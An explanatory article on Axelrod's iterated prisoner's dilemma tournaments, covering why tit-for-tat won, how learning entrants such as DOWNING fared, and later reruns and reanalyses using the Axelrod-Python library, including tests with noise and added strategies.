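# Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments and Whether Tit-for-Tat Survives Against Learning Algorithms

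## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what it means for tit-for-tat to survive

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. Historians of the game usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. When the same two players meet many times and can react to each other's past moves, the game becomes the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. TFT won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 and described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), and it has since been the standard example of how cooperation can arise among self-interested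 parties. Its opponents in those tournaments were mostly hand-written rules, so its wins don't show how well it does against algorithms that learn. That depends partly on how success is measured.

### The game played once

The name comes from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told to explain the game. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

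Four payoffs describe the game. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each player the reward R, and mutual defection gives each the punishment P. With the values from Axelrod's tournaments, a player's own points are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
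| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* defines the prisoner's dilemma by two conditions on these numbers, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The first creates the dilemma. A player who defects scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning it scores higher whatever the opponent does. The same is true for the other player, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

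The condition 2R > T + S matters only when the game repeats, because two players could then take turns exploiting each other. Each would score 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, and the condition ensures that both score higher by cooperating every round.

### Repetition and an uncertain end

Repetition alone does not remove the case for defection. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds. Defecting in round 100 cannot affect any later round, so both defect. Nothing that happens in round 99 can then change round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so both players defect from the start.

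People do not play that way, as Flood and Dresher found when they had two colleagues play the game 100 times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) summarises the comments that the mathematician John Nash sent them about the experiment. Nash pointed out that human players cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves, and he distinguished games of known length from games with a fixed chance of ending after each round.

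Players can't use backward induction when they don't know which round will be the last. Axelrod models this with a weight w between 0 and 1, which is the value of the next round's payoff relative to the present one's. It can represent the probability that the game continues, the players' impatience, or both. If w = 0.9 and the opponent plays TFT, cooperating throughout earns 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point, discounted, in each later round, for a total of 14. If w = 0.3, defecting earns more, about 5.4 points compared with 4.3, so cooperating with TFT is the better choice only when w is high enough.

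Even then, no strategy is best against every opponent. Axelrod proves this with two opponents. Against one that always defects, the best reply is always to defect. Against one that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, the best reply, for large enough w, is never to defect. These replies start with different moves, and the player must choose the first move before learning anything about the opponent. A chess player can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move available, but the same assumption in the IPD leads to mutual defection.

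### Strategies and their notation

A strategy is a complete plan for playing the match. Formally, it is a function from the history of the match (both players' moves in every earlier round) to a probability of cooperating in the next round. Even without randomisation, the number of possible strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. In a two-round game, a player can face five situations (the opening, and one for each of the four outcomes of round one), so there are 2⁵ = 32 strategies. With a third round, there are 21 situations and more than two million strategies.

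Much of the theory therefore deals with memory-one strategies, which look back only one round. Four probabilities and a first move define such a strategy. The probabilities are the chances of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes, with the player's own move written first: CC, CD, DC, DD. So CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected. Four familiar strategies look like this:

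| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grim trigger, the unforgiving strategy from Axelrod's proof, defects for the rest of the match after a single defection by the opponent. It needs to remember only the last round, because its own last move shows whether it has already been triggered. Once it has defected, every later outcome begins with D (its own move is written first), and its probability of cooperating after any such outcome is 0. TFT differs from it only after DC, when the opponent has cooperated despite TFT's defection. TFT then goes back to cooperating.

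For strategies that ignore their own last move, *Direct Reciprocity* shortens the notation to (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and q is the probability of cooperating after the opponent defects. TFT is (1, 0). Grim trigger can't be written this way because it depends on its own past move. Many strategies fit neither notation. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, has to look back two rounds because it defects only after two defections in a row.

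### A match of 200 rounds

When two TFT players meet, both cooperate in every round, and each has 600 points after 200 rounds. Against always-defect, TFT cooperates in the first round and gets 0 points while its opponent gets 5. Both then defect for the remaining 199 rounds and each gets 1 point per round, so TFT finishes with 199 points and always-defect with 204.

TFT can never outscore its opponent in a 200-round match, and it can lose by at most 5 points. The gap between the two players' scores changes only in rounds where exactly one of them defects, and each such round earns the defector T − S = 5 points more than the other player. The final gap is therefore 5 times the difference between their numbers of defections. TFT defects once for each time the opponent defected in rounds 1 to 199, because it copies each of those moves one round later. Only a defection in round 200 goes unanswered,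 so TFT ties with any opponent that cooperates in the last round and loses by exactly 5 points to any other. For example, an opponent that cooperates 199 times and then defects beats TFT by 602 to 597.

A strategy that never wins a match can still win a round robin, where every entrant plays every other and the highest total score wins. The table shows each strategy's score against each opponent over 200 rounds. It includes the four strategies above and suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then plays like TFT.

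| Points earned by ↓ against → | Always-cooperate | TFT | Grim trigger | Suspicious TFT | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 600 | 600 | 600 | 597 | 0 |
| TFT | 600 | 600 | 600 | 500 | 199 |
| Grim trigger | 600 | 600 | 600 | 203 | 199 |
| Suspicious TFT | 602 | 500 | 203 | 200 | 200 |
| Always-defect | 1,000 | 204 | 204 | 200 | 200 |

In a field of TFT, grim trigger, suspicious TFT and always-defect, where each plays the other three once, TFT finishes first with 1,299 points, ahead of grim trigger with 1,002, suspicious TFT with 903 and always-defect with 608. TFT ties two matches and loses one. Always-defect comes last without losing a match, because beating an opponent by 204 to 199 scores far fewer points than tying at 600. TFT outscores grim trigger because it forgives. Against suspicious TFT, TFT alternates between exploiting and being exploited and scores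 500, while grim trigger locks both players into mutual defection and scores 203.

If always-cooperate replaces suspicious TFT, always-defect scores 1,000 points against it and moves from last place to first with 1,408, just ahead of TFT and grim trigger on 1,399 each. The ranking also depends on whether entrants play copies of themselves. If they do, as in Axelrod's tournaments, TFT and grim trigger lead again with 1,999 points each and always-defect drops to last with 1,608. *Direct Reciprocity* reports a similar tournament of five strategies, including always-cooperate, in which always-defect came first and TFT third.

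### Three senses of survival

Ranking high in a round robin is the simplest sense in which TFT might survive, and the closest to Axelrod's original result. As the example shows, a strategy's rank always depends on the rules and on which other strategies entered. Unless we can explain why those strategies entered, finishing first against them is little evidence of how a strategy would rank in a different field.

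Survival can also mean persisting in a population where successful strategies spread. In the most common model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each strategy's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its score and divided by the population's average score. A strategy that relies on exploiting weak opponents therefore does worse as they become rarer. If TFT, always-cooperate and always-defect start with equal shares and play 200-round matches against the whole population, always-defect scores best in the first generation, averaging 468 points to TFT's 466. But always-cooperate averages only 400, so its share shrinks and always-defect has fewer opponents to exploit. In the second generation, TFT averages about 459 and always-defect about 441. TFT stays ahead from then on, and always-defect dies out. The model still assumes a fixed list of strategies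 that never change, so only their shares vary.

With opponents that learn, the test is instead whether cooperation continues while they adapt. TFT's score matters less here than the share of rounds that end in mutual cooperation once the learner's behavior has stabilized. A learner that comes to defect in every round beats TFT by only 5 points in a match, so TFT may keep a respectable rank in a field full of defectors even though cooperation has collapsed.

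What a learner can learn from TFT depends on how it assigns credit for its points. Starting from mutual cooperation, a learner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 points and then 0, instead of the 6 it would have earned by cooperating in both rounds. A learner that keeps defecting gets 5 points and then 1 a round instead of 3. Both lose points overall, but the loss begins a round after the first defection. A learner that credits each move only with the points from the same round will always find defection better, by 5 to 3 when TFT cooperates and by 1 to 0 when TFT defects. TFT's retaliation can therefore discourage defection only in a learner that connects its present move with the next round's payoff.

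Axelrod saw a version of this problem among his own entrants. Several elaborate rules tried to maximise their score while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment, as a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella treats the clouds, and they often ended up in mutual defection. A learner playing against TFT can safely assume that TFT's rule will stay the same, but it makes a mistake if it ignores how TFT's moves depend on its own. When two learners meet, the rule each one faces also changes during play, and Axelrod judged that none of the rules in either tournament handled such mutual adaptation well.

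### Four kinds of entrant

Experiments on the IPD have used quite different kinds of players. TFT is a hand-written rule, meaning that a person decided in advance how it responds to every history. A hand-written rule can be elaborate and include statistical estimates of the opponent's behaviour, as long as its author wrote it out in full.

A pre-trained strategy has parameters that a machine optimises before the tournament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several designs, including lookup tables, which assign a move to each recent pattern of play, and small neural networks, whose connection weights are trained against a large library of other strategies. The parameters stay fixed during the tournament, so the player reacts to its opponent, as TFT does, but no longer learns.

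A learning algorithm changes the player's strategy during play, based on experience. The line between a learner and a fixed strategy is not sharp within a single match, because any learner that starts from a known state is also a function from histories to moves. But after a thousand matches, TFT still follows the same rule as in the first, whereas a learner that carries its experience forward may play quite differently, and the opponents it met may be the reason.

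A language model typically receives the rules and the record of past rounds as text and replies with a move. Its parameters usually stay fixed during a match, like those of a pre-trained strategy, but it was trained on general text rather than to score well in this game. That text may well include discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and TFT. The wording of the instructions can also affect how the model plays.

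Tit-for-tat works by punishing defection, but a fixed rule, a frozen network, a learner and a language model differ in whether and how punishment changes what they do next. Results for one kind of entrant therefore may not carry over to another.

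## Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod ran a computer tournament because he could learn little from existing research about how to play the IPD well. Psychologists had published hundreds of experiments on the game, but nearly all their subjects were playing it for the first time. Axelrod wanted players who already understood it, so he invited professional game theorists to send in programs. Most of them had published on game theory or the prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists.

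Axelrod mentions no prize money in his account. The entrants competed for rank and the recognition that came with it, since he published their names beside their scores. The list omits only the name of the person whose program finished 14th, just above a player that chose its moves at random.

### The first tournament

Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself and against RANDOM, which chose its moves at random and cooperated half the time. Axelrod ran the round robin five times to even out the effects of chance, for a total of 120,000 rounds. TFT won with an average of 504.5 points a match. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, wrote it. At four lines, it was the shortest program in the tournament.

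Most of the other entrants knew from a description Axelrod had sent them that TFT had come second in a preliminary tournament and first in a variant of it. Many tried to improve on TFT, but all of those attempts scored lower.

Axelrod calls a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect. For the first tournament, he also counted programs that were never the first to defect before the last couple of rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places among the fifteen players. The lowest-scoring of them averaged 472 points, and the best of the other seven averaged 401. Two nice programs get about 600 points each when they meet, and each nice program played eight of its fifteen matches against nice opponents, including the one against its own copy.

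The program entered by the Swiss mathematician Johann Joss shows how occasional unprovoked defections could lower both players' scores. JOSS played like TFT, except that it defected 10 percent of the time after the opponent cooperated. In one match against TFT, both players cooperated until JOSS defected in round 6. TFT defected in round 7, JOSS in round 8, and they kept alternating. In round 25, another unprovoked defection by JOSS started a second alternation, in which each player defected in the rounds when it had been cooperating, so from then on both defected in every round. JOSS won the match by 241 points to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each player 600. Axelrod thought many entrants had allowed for the opponent's retaliation but had overlooked how their own program would respond to it.

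### DOWNING, an early learner

The entry closest to a learning algorithm in the first tournament was DOWNING, by the psychologist Leslie Downing, who had developed the idea as a possible explanation of how people play the game in laboratories. The program assumes that its opponent plays a fixed (p, q) strategy, cooperating with probability p after DOWNING cooperates and q after DOWNING defects. It estimates p and q from the match so far and makes the choice that would earn the most in the long run if those estimates were right. It starts over with each opponent. Later researchers call a learner that treats its opponent as fixed a naive learner.

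With the tournament's payoffs, the long-run averages per round against such an opponent are:

| DOWNING's plan | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3p |
| Always defect | 1 + 4q |
| Alternate | (1 + 4p + 3q) / 2 |

Against TFT, where p = 1 and q = 0, these come to 3, 1 and 2.5, so a learner with accurate estimates cooperates. If the opponent's moves don't depend on the learner's, p and q are equal and defecting always earns more.

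DOWNING's problem was its starting values. It began each match with both estimates at 0.5, which amounted to assuming that the opponent was unresponsive. Under those estimates, cooperation had an expected value of 1.5 points a round and defection 3, so DOWNING defected in round 1. The opponent's first move wasn't a response to anything, so DOWNING couldn't use it to update p or q, and it defected again in round 2.

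The rest of the match depended on the opponent. TFT defected in rounds 2 and 3, DOWNING's estimate of q fell to 0, and DOWNING cooperated from round 3 onwards. Both players finished with 597 points. Against grim trigger, entered by James Friedman, DOWNING cooperated twice, got no cooperation in return and defected for the rest of the match, which Friedman's entry won by 207 points to 202. The psychologist Rudy Nydegger's entry continued to cooperate so often that DOWNING exploited it and won by 398 points to 158.

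DOWNING's match against its own copy was nearly as bad as a match can be, with 202 points each. Both copies defect twice and then cooperate in round 3. Each copy counts the other's cooperation as a response to its own defection in round 2, so its estimate of q rises from 0 to 0.5, and defection again appears to score best. Both defect in round 4. Each copy counts the other's defection as a response to its own cooperation in round 3, and neither cooperates again.

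DOWNING finished tenth, with an average of 390.6, but Axelrod calls it the more important of two "kingmakers". The nice programs all scored about the same with each other, so their order depended on how they did against the rest. The last column below shows each program's average over the fourteen scores that remain in his table when the matches against DOWNING are removed.

| Entry | Average score | Score against DOWNING | Average without DOWNING |
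|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 504.5 | 597 | 498 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.4 | 601 | 493 |
| Nydegger | 485.5 | 158 | 509 |
| Grofman | 481.9 | 309 | 494 |
| Shubik | 480.7 | 271 | 496 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 477.8 | 200 | 498 |
| Friedman | 473.4 | 207 | 492 |
| Davis | 471.8 | 194 | 492 |

Without DOWNING, Nydegger's program would have won by 11 points and TFT would have finished second, barely ahead of the next entry. So TFT won the first tournament because the entries included DOWNING, a learning program that happened to learn to cooperate with TFT.

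### Three rules that would have won

Axelrod found at least three rules that would have beaten TFT in the first tournament. Tit-for-two-tats would have averaged 532 points. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample entry, so any of them could have won by submitting it. LOOK AHEAD, which had won the preliminary tournament using techniques from chess programs, would have averaged 520.

The best of the three was a version of DOWNING that initially assumed opponents would be responsive. It would have averaged 542 points and won by a wide margin. It used the same learning method as the original, so the difference between first place and tenth came entirely from the initial assumption about opponents.

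Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive, too slow to forgive and too pessimistic about the other side. He sent everyone who entered the second tournament a report of his analysis, including the rules that would have won the first.

### The second tournament

The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, many more than the first. Axelrod had invited the first group back and advertised in magazines for users of small computers. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) stresses that they could take the lessons of the first tournament into account. They also knew that their rivals had read the same report on it.

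For the second tournament, Axelrod replaced the fixed match length with a random one. In the first tournament, a program could defect safely at the end because its author knew that round 200 was the last. The new rules gave each round a 0.346 percent chance of being the last, which makes the median match 200 rounds long. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths at random beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used them for every pair of players. The average was 151 rounds, so steady mutual cooperation earned an average of 453 points per match.

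The rules allowed anyone to submit any program, including someone else's, but only Rapoport submitted TFT. It won again, with an average of 434.73 points. Danny Champion's program came second with 433.88, less than a point behind in a match of 151 rounds, and Otto Borufsen's came third with 431.77.

Nice programs again tended to score higher, though less decisively than in the first tournament. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including 14 of the top 15 but only one of the bottom 15. The correlation between niceness and score was 0.58. Program length made no significant difference, so TFT's win is weak evidence that simple programs do better in general.

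### TESTER and TRANQUILIZER

The rules that would have won the first tournament did poorly in the second. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats, which came 24th. Downing and one other person entered the revised DOWNING, and both copies finished in the bottom half. Axelrod attributes this to the different lessons people drew from his report. Some decided to be nice and forgiving, while others reasoned that if the other entrants did the same, they could gain by exploiting them.

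David Gladstein's TESTER was an entry of the second kind. It defects in the first round to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever defects, TESTER cooperates as an apology and plays TFT for the rest of the match. Otherwise, it cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 and then defects every second round. Tit-for-two-tats never retaliates, because TESTER never defects twice in a row unless its opponent has defected. As a result, tit-for-two-tats averages about 1.5 points a round while TESTER averages about 4. TFT defects in round 2, which triggers the apology, and scores only 1 point less than it would if both sides cooperated throughout.

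TESTER also exploited the revised DOWNING, whose calculations led it to keep cooperating. A learner that expects the other player to answer every defection with defection sets q to 0, so cooperating is worth 3p a round and alternating between cooperation and defection is worth 0.5 + 2p. Cooperating is better as long as p is above 0.5, and TESTER cooperates just over half the time. A single defection would have brought out TESTER's apology, but the revised DOWNING's optimism, which would have won it the first tournament, kept it from defecting and finding this out.

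Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER waits longer before defecting without provocation. It usually cooperates for the first one or two dozen rounds, until cooperation seems well established. If the opponent doesn't retaliate against its first defections, it defects more often. But as long as it averages at least 2.25 points a round, it never defects twice in a row or in more than a quarter of the rounds.

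TRANQUILIZER finished only 27th and TESTER 46th, because long exchanges of retaliation with other opponents cancelled out their gains from lenient ones. But they lowered the lenient programs' scores, while TFT, which retaliates immediately after every defection, lost almost nothing to either.

### Testing the result in other fields

Since a different set of entrants might have produced a different winner, Axelrod looked for a way to vary the field without holding another tournament. He first used regression to find a few opponents whose results could stand in for the whole. Five were enough. If S₆ is a program's score against the entry that finished sixth, and so on, its predicted average is

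T = 120.0 + 0.202 S₆ + 0.198 S₃₀ + 0.110 S₃₅ + 0.072 S₄₆ + 0.086 S₂₇.

The 46th and 27th entries were TESTER and TRANQUILIZER. The 30th, REVISED STATE TRANSITION, was another learner. It estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of the four outcomes of a round, then played the best reply. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.979, so the five opponents account for 96 percent of the variance in scores. (Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, give 0.979 as R-squared, but in Axelrod's book 0.979 is the correlation and R-squared is 0.96.) TFT scored 453 against the first three opponents, 452 against TESTER and 446 against TRANQUILIZER.

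Axelrod then constructed five hypothetical tournaments, each of which made one representative's influence on the scores five times as large. A sixth did the same for the residuals, the part of each score that the formula doesn't explain. TFT won five of the six. In the one that gave extra weight to REVISED STATE TRANSITION, it came second to a program by Robert Leyland that had finished 49th in the real tournament. Like TRANQUILIZER, Leyland's program began by cooperating and then tested how far it could exploit the other player. Against REVISED STATE TRANSITION, which is a learning program, it scored 90 points more than TFT did. Axelrod also reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misperceive the opponent's last move, and TFT won that too.

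Axelrod considers the six variants a strong test. They show that TFT's win didn't depend on the exact mix of entries, which matters because its lead was so small. But every variant reweights the results of the same 63 programs, so none tests TFT against a new strategy. TFT lost only in the variant that gave more weight to a learner that could be misled.

### Simulated generations

Axelrod also checked what would happen if people kept holding the tournament and copying the entries that had done well. He called this an ecological simulation, and it uses the population model described earlier, in which shares grow in proportion to score. He used only the table of scores from the second tournament, so the programs didn't play any new matches. He gave all 63 programs equal shares at the start. In each generation, he recalculated every program's average score, weighting each opponent by its current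 share, and updated the shares from the new averages.

In the first generation, the weighted average is the tournament score. TFT's share therefore becomes almost twice that of the last-placed program, which had averaged 220.50, but only 0.2 percent larger than Champion's. Large differences in score change the shares much faster than small ones, which take many generations to matter. The eleven lowest-ranked programs had lost half their share by the fifth generation. By the fiftieth, the bottom third had nearly disappeared and most of the middle third had begun to shrink.

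Paul Harrington's program shows why exploiting others fails in the long run in this model. It was a variant of TFT that defected in round 37 and then with increasing frequency, unless the opponent retaliated at once. It was the only entry in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, and it had come eighth largely by scoring well against weak programs. For about 200 generations its share grew along with those of TFT and the other leaders. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, so its average score fell behind that of the nice programs, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct.

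TFT led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program after a thousand generations. Nice programs all score 453 against one another, so once the others have died out, every survivor has the same average and the shares stop changing. The simulation therefore leads to a mixture of nice strategies in which TFT has the largest share. This does not support Axelrod's suggestion that virtually everyone might eventually use TFT. Axelrod distinguishes the simulation from an evolutionary model, in which mutation would introduce new rules. He added mutation in 1987, using a genetic algorithm.

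### Axelrod's explanation of TFT's success

Axelrod attributes TFT's record to a combination of properties. It is nice, so it avoids unnecessary conflict. It is provocable, meaning it responds to an unprovoked defection, which protected it from TESTER and TRANQUILIZER. It is forgiving, because it punishes a defection once and then returns to cooperation if the opponent does. And it isn't envious, since it can win a tournament without outscoring any opponent. When Axelrod had his students play the game, he told them to ignore the other player's score, but they compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one defected to get ahead, and both ended up with less.

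The last property is clarity. TFT is easy to recognise, and an opponent that recognises it can do no better than cooperate. Complicated programs sometimes looked random to their opponents, which then gained nothing by cooperating with them.

Clarity is the hardest of these properties to carry over to other fields of entrants, because many of the second tournament's programs were written with TFT already in mind. The entrants had read that TFT won the first tournament and could design their programs to cooperate with it. Axelrod grants that part of its success may have come from rules that anticipated its presence. A program written without knowledge of TFT has to learn from the moves alone that cooperation scores better, and whether it does so depends on its learning method. DOWNING learned this within three rounds against TFT but never did against a copy of itself.

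Axelrod claims that TFT is robust, meaning that it does very well in a wide range of fields. He doesn't claim that it is the best strategy, because he had proved that no rule is best in every field. His advice on forgiveness also depends on the field. He recommends more forgiveness than TFT shows when the main danger is endless retaliation, as in the first tournament. When other players are good at exploiting leniency, as in the second, he thinks that answering each defection with roughly one of your own is about right.

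## Reruns and reanalyses of Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod published one set of results for each tournament, so it is hard to tell from his account how much TFT's wins depended on luck, the scoring rules or the other programs entered. Later researchers have investigated this by rerunning the programs or recalculating the published scores. Both methods leave the submitted programs unchanged, so they can show that TFT would have lost under another rule or against a different set of programs, but not what people would have submitted if they had known about that rule beforehand.

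In 2015, the mathematician Vincent Knight started Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for running iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. He asked Axelrod whether any of the original code still existed. Axelrod no longer had the programs from the first tournament, but those from the second were online.

### Running the second tournament again

The surviving files contain all the entries in Fortran, but not the final version of the program that ran the matches. Knight and colleagues got the Fortran to compile on modern machines and wrote a Python interface that calls each entry's own code. The records they worked from lacked one of the five match lengths. They inferred it was 156 rounds, the only value that fits the other four lengths and the reported average of 151.

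They then ran the tournament 25,000 times. TFT again had the highest average score, and most entries finished within three places of their original rank. Axelrod's five representative opponents still accounted for about 96 percent of the variance in scores. But TFT won only about 63 percent of the individual runs, so Axelrod had a better than one in three chance of announcing a different winner. Otto Borufsen's program, labelled k42r in the files, won about 31 percent (35 percent according to the paper's discussion section). The entrants and match lengths were the same every time, so the winner changed only because some programs make random choices.

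The largest discrepancy was in the rank of Danny Champion's program, which came second in 1980 and 12th in the rerun. It cooperates for ten rounds and plays TFT for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected and the opponent's cooperation rate so far is below both 60 percent and a randomly drawn number. The program calculates that rate by counting the opponent's cooperative moves, but the original code never resets the count when a new match begins. Axelrod (1996), in *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)*, tells users to compile the entries so that their variables keep their values between calls. Champion's count would then carry over from match to match, the calculated cooperation rate would soon exceed 60 percent against anyone, and the program would stop retaliating after round 25.

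Nobody knows whether this happened in 1980, because it depended on the compiler. Knight and his co-authors added the missing reset for their rerun. They also tried a separate Python version of Champion's program, but the program's rank still changed more than any other entry's.

### How Borufsen's program works

The strategy k42r plays Tit-for-Tat most of the time. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* reconstructs the rules that k42r adds. It cooperates once if both players have defected three times in a row, and it skips its next retaliation if the players are stuck taking turns to defect.

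Suppose that k42r and TFT are cooperating and TFT defects once by mistake. k42r retaliates in the next round, TFT retaliates in the round after, and the two begin taking turns defecting. When k42r is due to retaliate for the third time, it cooperates instead, and both players cooperate from then on. Two TFT players would keep alternating for the rest of the match and average 2.5 points a round. k42r can also get itself and TFT out of mutual defection. It cooperates once, which starts the two alternating, and then skips a retaliation, which ends the alternation.

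k42r also reviews its opponent every 25 rounds, beginning in round 27. If the opponent has cooperated fewer than three times since the last review, k42r defects until the next one. It does the same if the opponent appears to be playing at random, which it judges by two conditions: the opponent has cooperated between 8 and 17 times, and less than 70 percent of those moves came in response to k42r's own cooperation.

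These rules hurt k42r against some opponents and help it against others. Against always-defect, k42r keeps offering to cooperate in the early rounds and gives up six more points than TFT before the first review. Once it has identified a random player, it averages 3 points a round by defecting, compared with 2.25 for TFT. But most matches in the second tournament never triggered these rules. In the reproduced tournament, players cooperated in 75 percent of rounds, and only the bottom 14 percent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Nice programs never defect against each other, so k42r and TFT play identically against them. Their overall cooperation rates were 91.6 and 92.2 percent, and in 1980 they finished about three points a match apart.

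### Adding a few entrants

The library contains 209 strategies that weren't in Axelrod's tournament. Knight and colleagues worked out which strategy would have won if Axelrod had received one, two, three or four of them as extra entries. They covered every possible combination, 78.8 million tournaments in all.

| Strategies added | Number of tournaments | Won by TFT | Won by k42r |
|---|---|---|---|
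| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

The paper describes one extra entrant as substantially raising TFT's probability of winning, presumably from the 63 percent in the 25,000 runs to 84.7 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The 63 percent is the share of replays TFT won with one fixed field, in which only luck varied. For the enlarged fields, the researchers reused the results of one very large tournament in which every pair had met 250 times at each match length. That evens out most of the luck and gives each field a single winner. TFT came first with 177 of the 209 possible newcomers, or 84.7 percent. Since TFT has the highest average score in the original field, the comparison should probably start from close to 100 percent, and on that basis adding a strategy lowers TFT's share.

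None of the 209 newcomers won when it entered alone. TFT lost 32 of those tournaments, 31 to k42r and one to the program by Jim Graaskamp and Ken Katzen. Even when four newcomers were added, they won less than 2 percent of the tournaments. Newcomers mainly affected which of the original programs came first, much as DOWNING had in the first tournament.

The paper treats these results as a sign of TFT's robustness. In his blog post about the paper, Knight concludes nearly the opposite, that the field suited TFT unusually well and "generalising from that tournament is a mistake". His reading is better, because adding four entrants to a field of 63 is a mild test (they make up only 6 percent of the total), and many of the original programs were written by people who knew that TFT had won before.

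### Larger and noisier fields

A somewhat stronger test added the entrants from the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's 2012 tournament. ZD-GTFT-2 won with 2.834 points a round, followed by k42r, generous tit-for-tat, which forgives defections with a fixed probability, and TFT, with 2.812. ZD-GTFT-2 is a zero-determinant strategy, meaning a memory-one strategy that forces a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, it always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and otherwise forgives with a probability of 1/8 or 1/4, depending on its own last move. All four strategies cooperated in more than 88 percent of rounds, so the kind of play that Axelrod had recommended still did well, with a little more forgiveness.

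TFT did much worse when the researchers added all 209 library strategies to the original 63. It came 57th out of 272. A lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won with 2.802 points a round. Eleven of the top 15 had an advantage because they were pre-trained against the library's strategies, which they then faced in the tournament. The best original entry, k42r, came 16th with 2.735 points.

Omega TFT, a variant of TFT, was the best hand-written strategy, finishing third with a score of 2.786. Two versions of Gradual came ninth and 14th. Gradual answers an opponent's first defection with one defection, the second with two and so on, and follows each punishment with two rounds of cooperation. The leaders cooperated with one another but seem to have exploited weaker players, which were more common here. Players cooperated in 63 percent of rounds, compared with 75 percent in the original.

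The next table shows how seven of the original entries performed in these fields, with and without noise (a small chance that a player's intended move is flipped).

| Entry | Axelrod's second tournament | Same field, 1% noise | Stewart and Plotkin's entrants added | 272 strategies | 272, 1% noise | 272, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 28 | 4 | 57 | 70 | 69 |
| Champion | 2 | 44 | 8 | 85 | 126 | 156 |
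| Borufsen (k42r) | 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 25 | 21 |
| Maynard Smith (tit-for-two-tats) | 24 | 38 | 27 | 132 | 104 | 71 |
| Dawes and Batell | 36 | 3 | 31 | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| Downing (revised DOWNING) | 40 | 7 | 35 | 32 | 23 | 11 |
| Batell | 47 | 1 | 50 | 28 | 5 | 18 |

With 1 percent noise, TFT fell from first to 28th without any new entrants. TFT responds to accidental defections as it does to deliberate ones, so one accident can start a long exchange of retaliation. k42r, which has a rule for ending such exchanges, came eighth (tenth according to the paper's text). Mark Batell's program, which had come 47th in 1980, won. It cooperated in 61 percent of rounds, compared with 70 percent for TFT and an average of 65 percent.

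Axelrod found that TFT still won the first tournament when players misperceived 1 percent of moves. That result evidently doesn't hold for the second tournament's entries when moves are flipped.

Downing's program, the most interesting case for the question of learning, rose from 40th to 7th when noise was added. One plausible reason is that it estimates its opponent's behavior from the whole match, so a single flipped move changes those estimates only slightly, whereas the same flip determines TFT's next move.

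Knight and his co-authors acknowledge that testing these programs with noise is not quite fair, because many entrants would probably have added error correction if the rules had mentioned noise. The noisy ranking shows which of the 1980 programs tolerate noise, but a noisy tournament announced in 1980 would have drawn different programs, perhaps including a more forgiving one from Anatol Rapoport.

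### Reconstructing the first tournament

Since the first tournament's code is lost, rerunning it means rewriting the programs from Axelrod's descriptions, some of which are vague. For example, Axelrod explained that the anonymous entry used a complicated process to adjust its probability of cooperating, which was often between 30 and 70 percent. The library's version picks a probability in that range instead.

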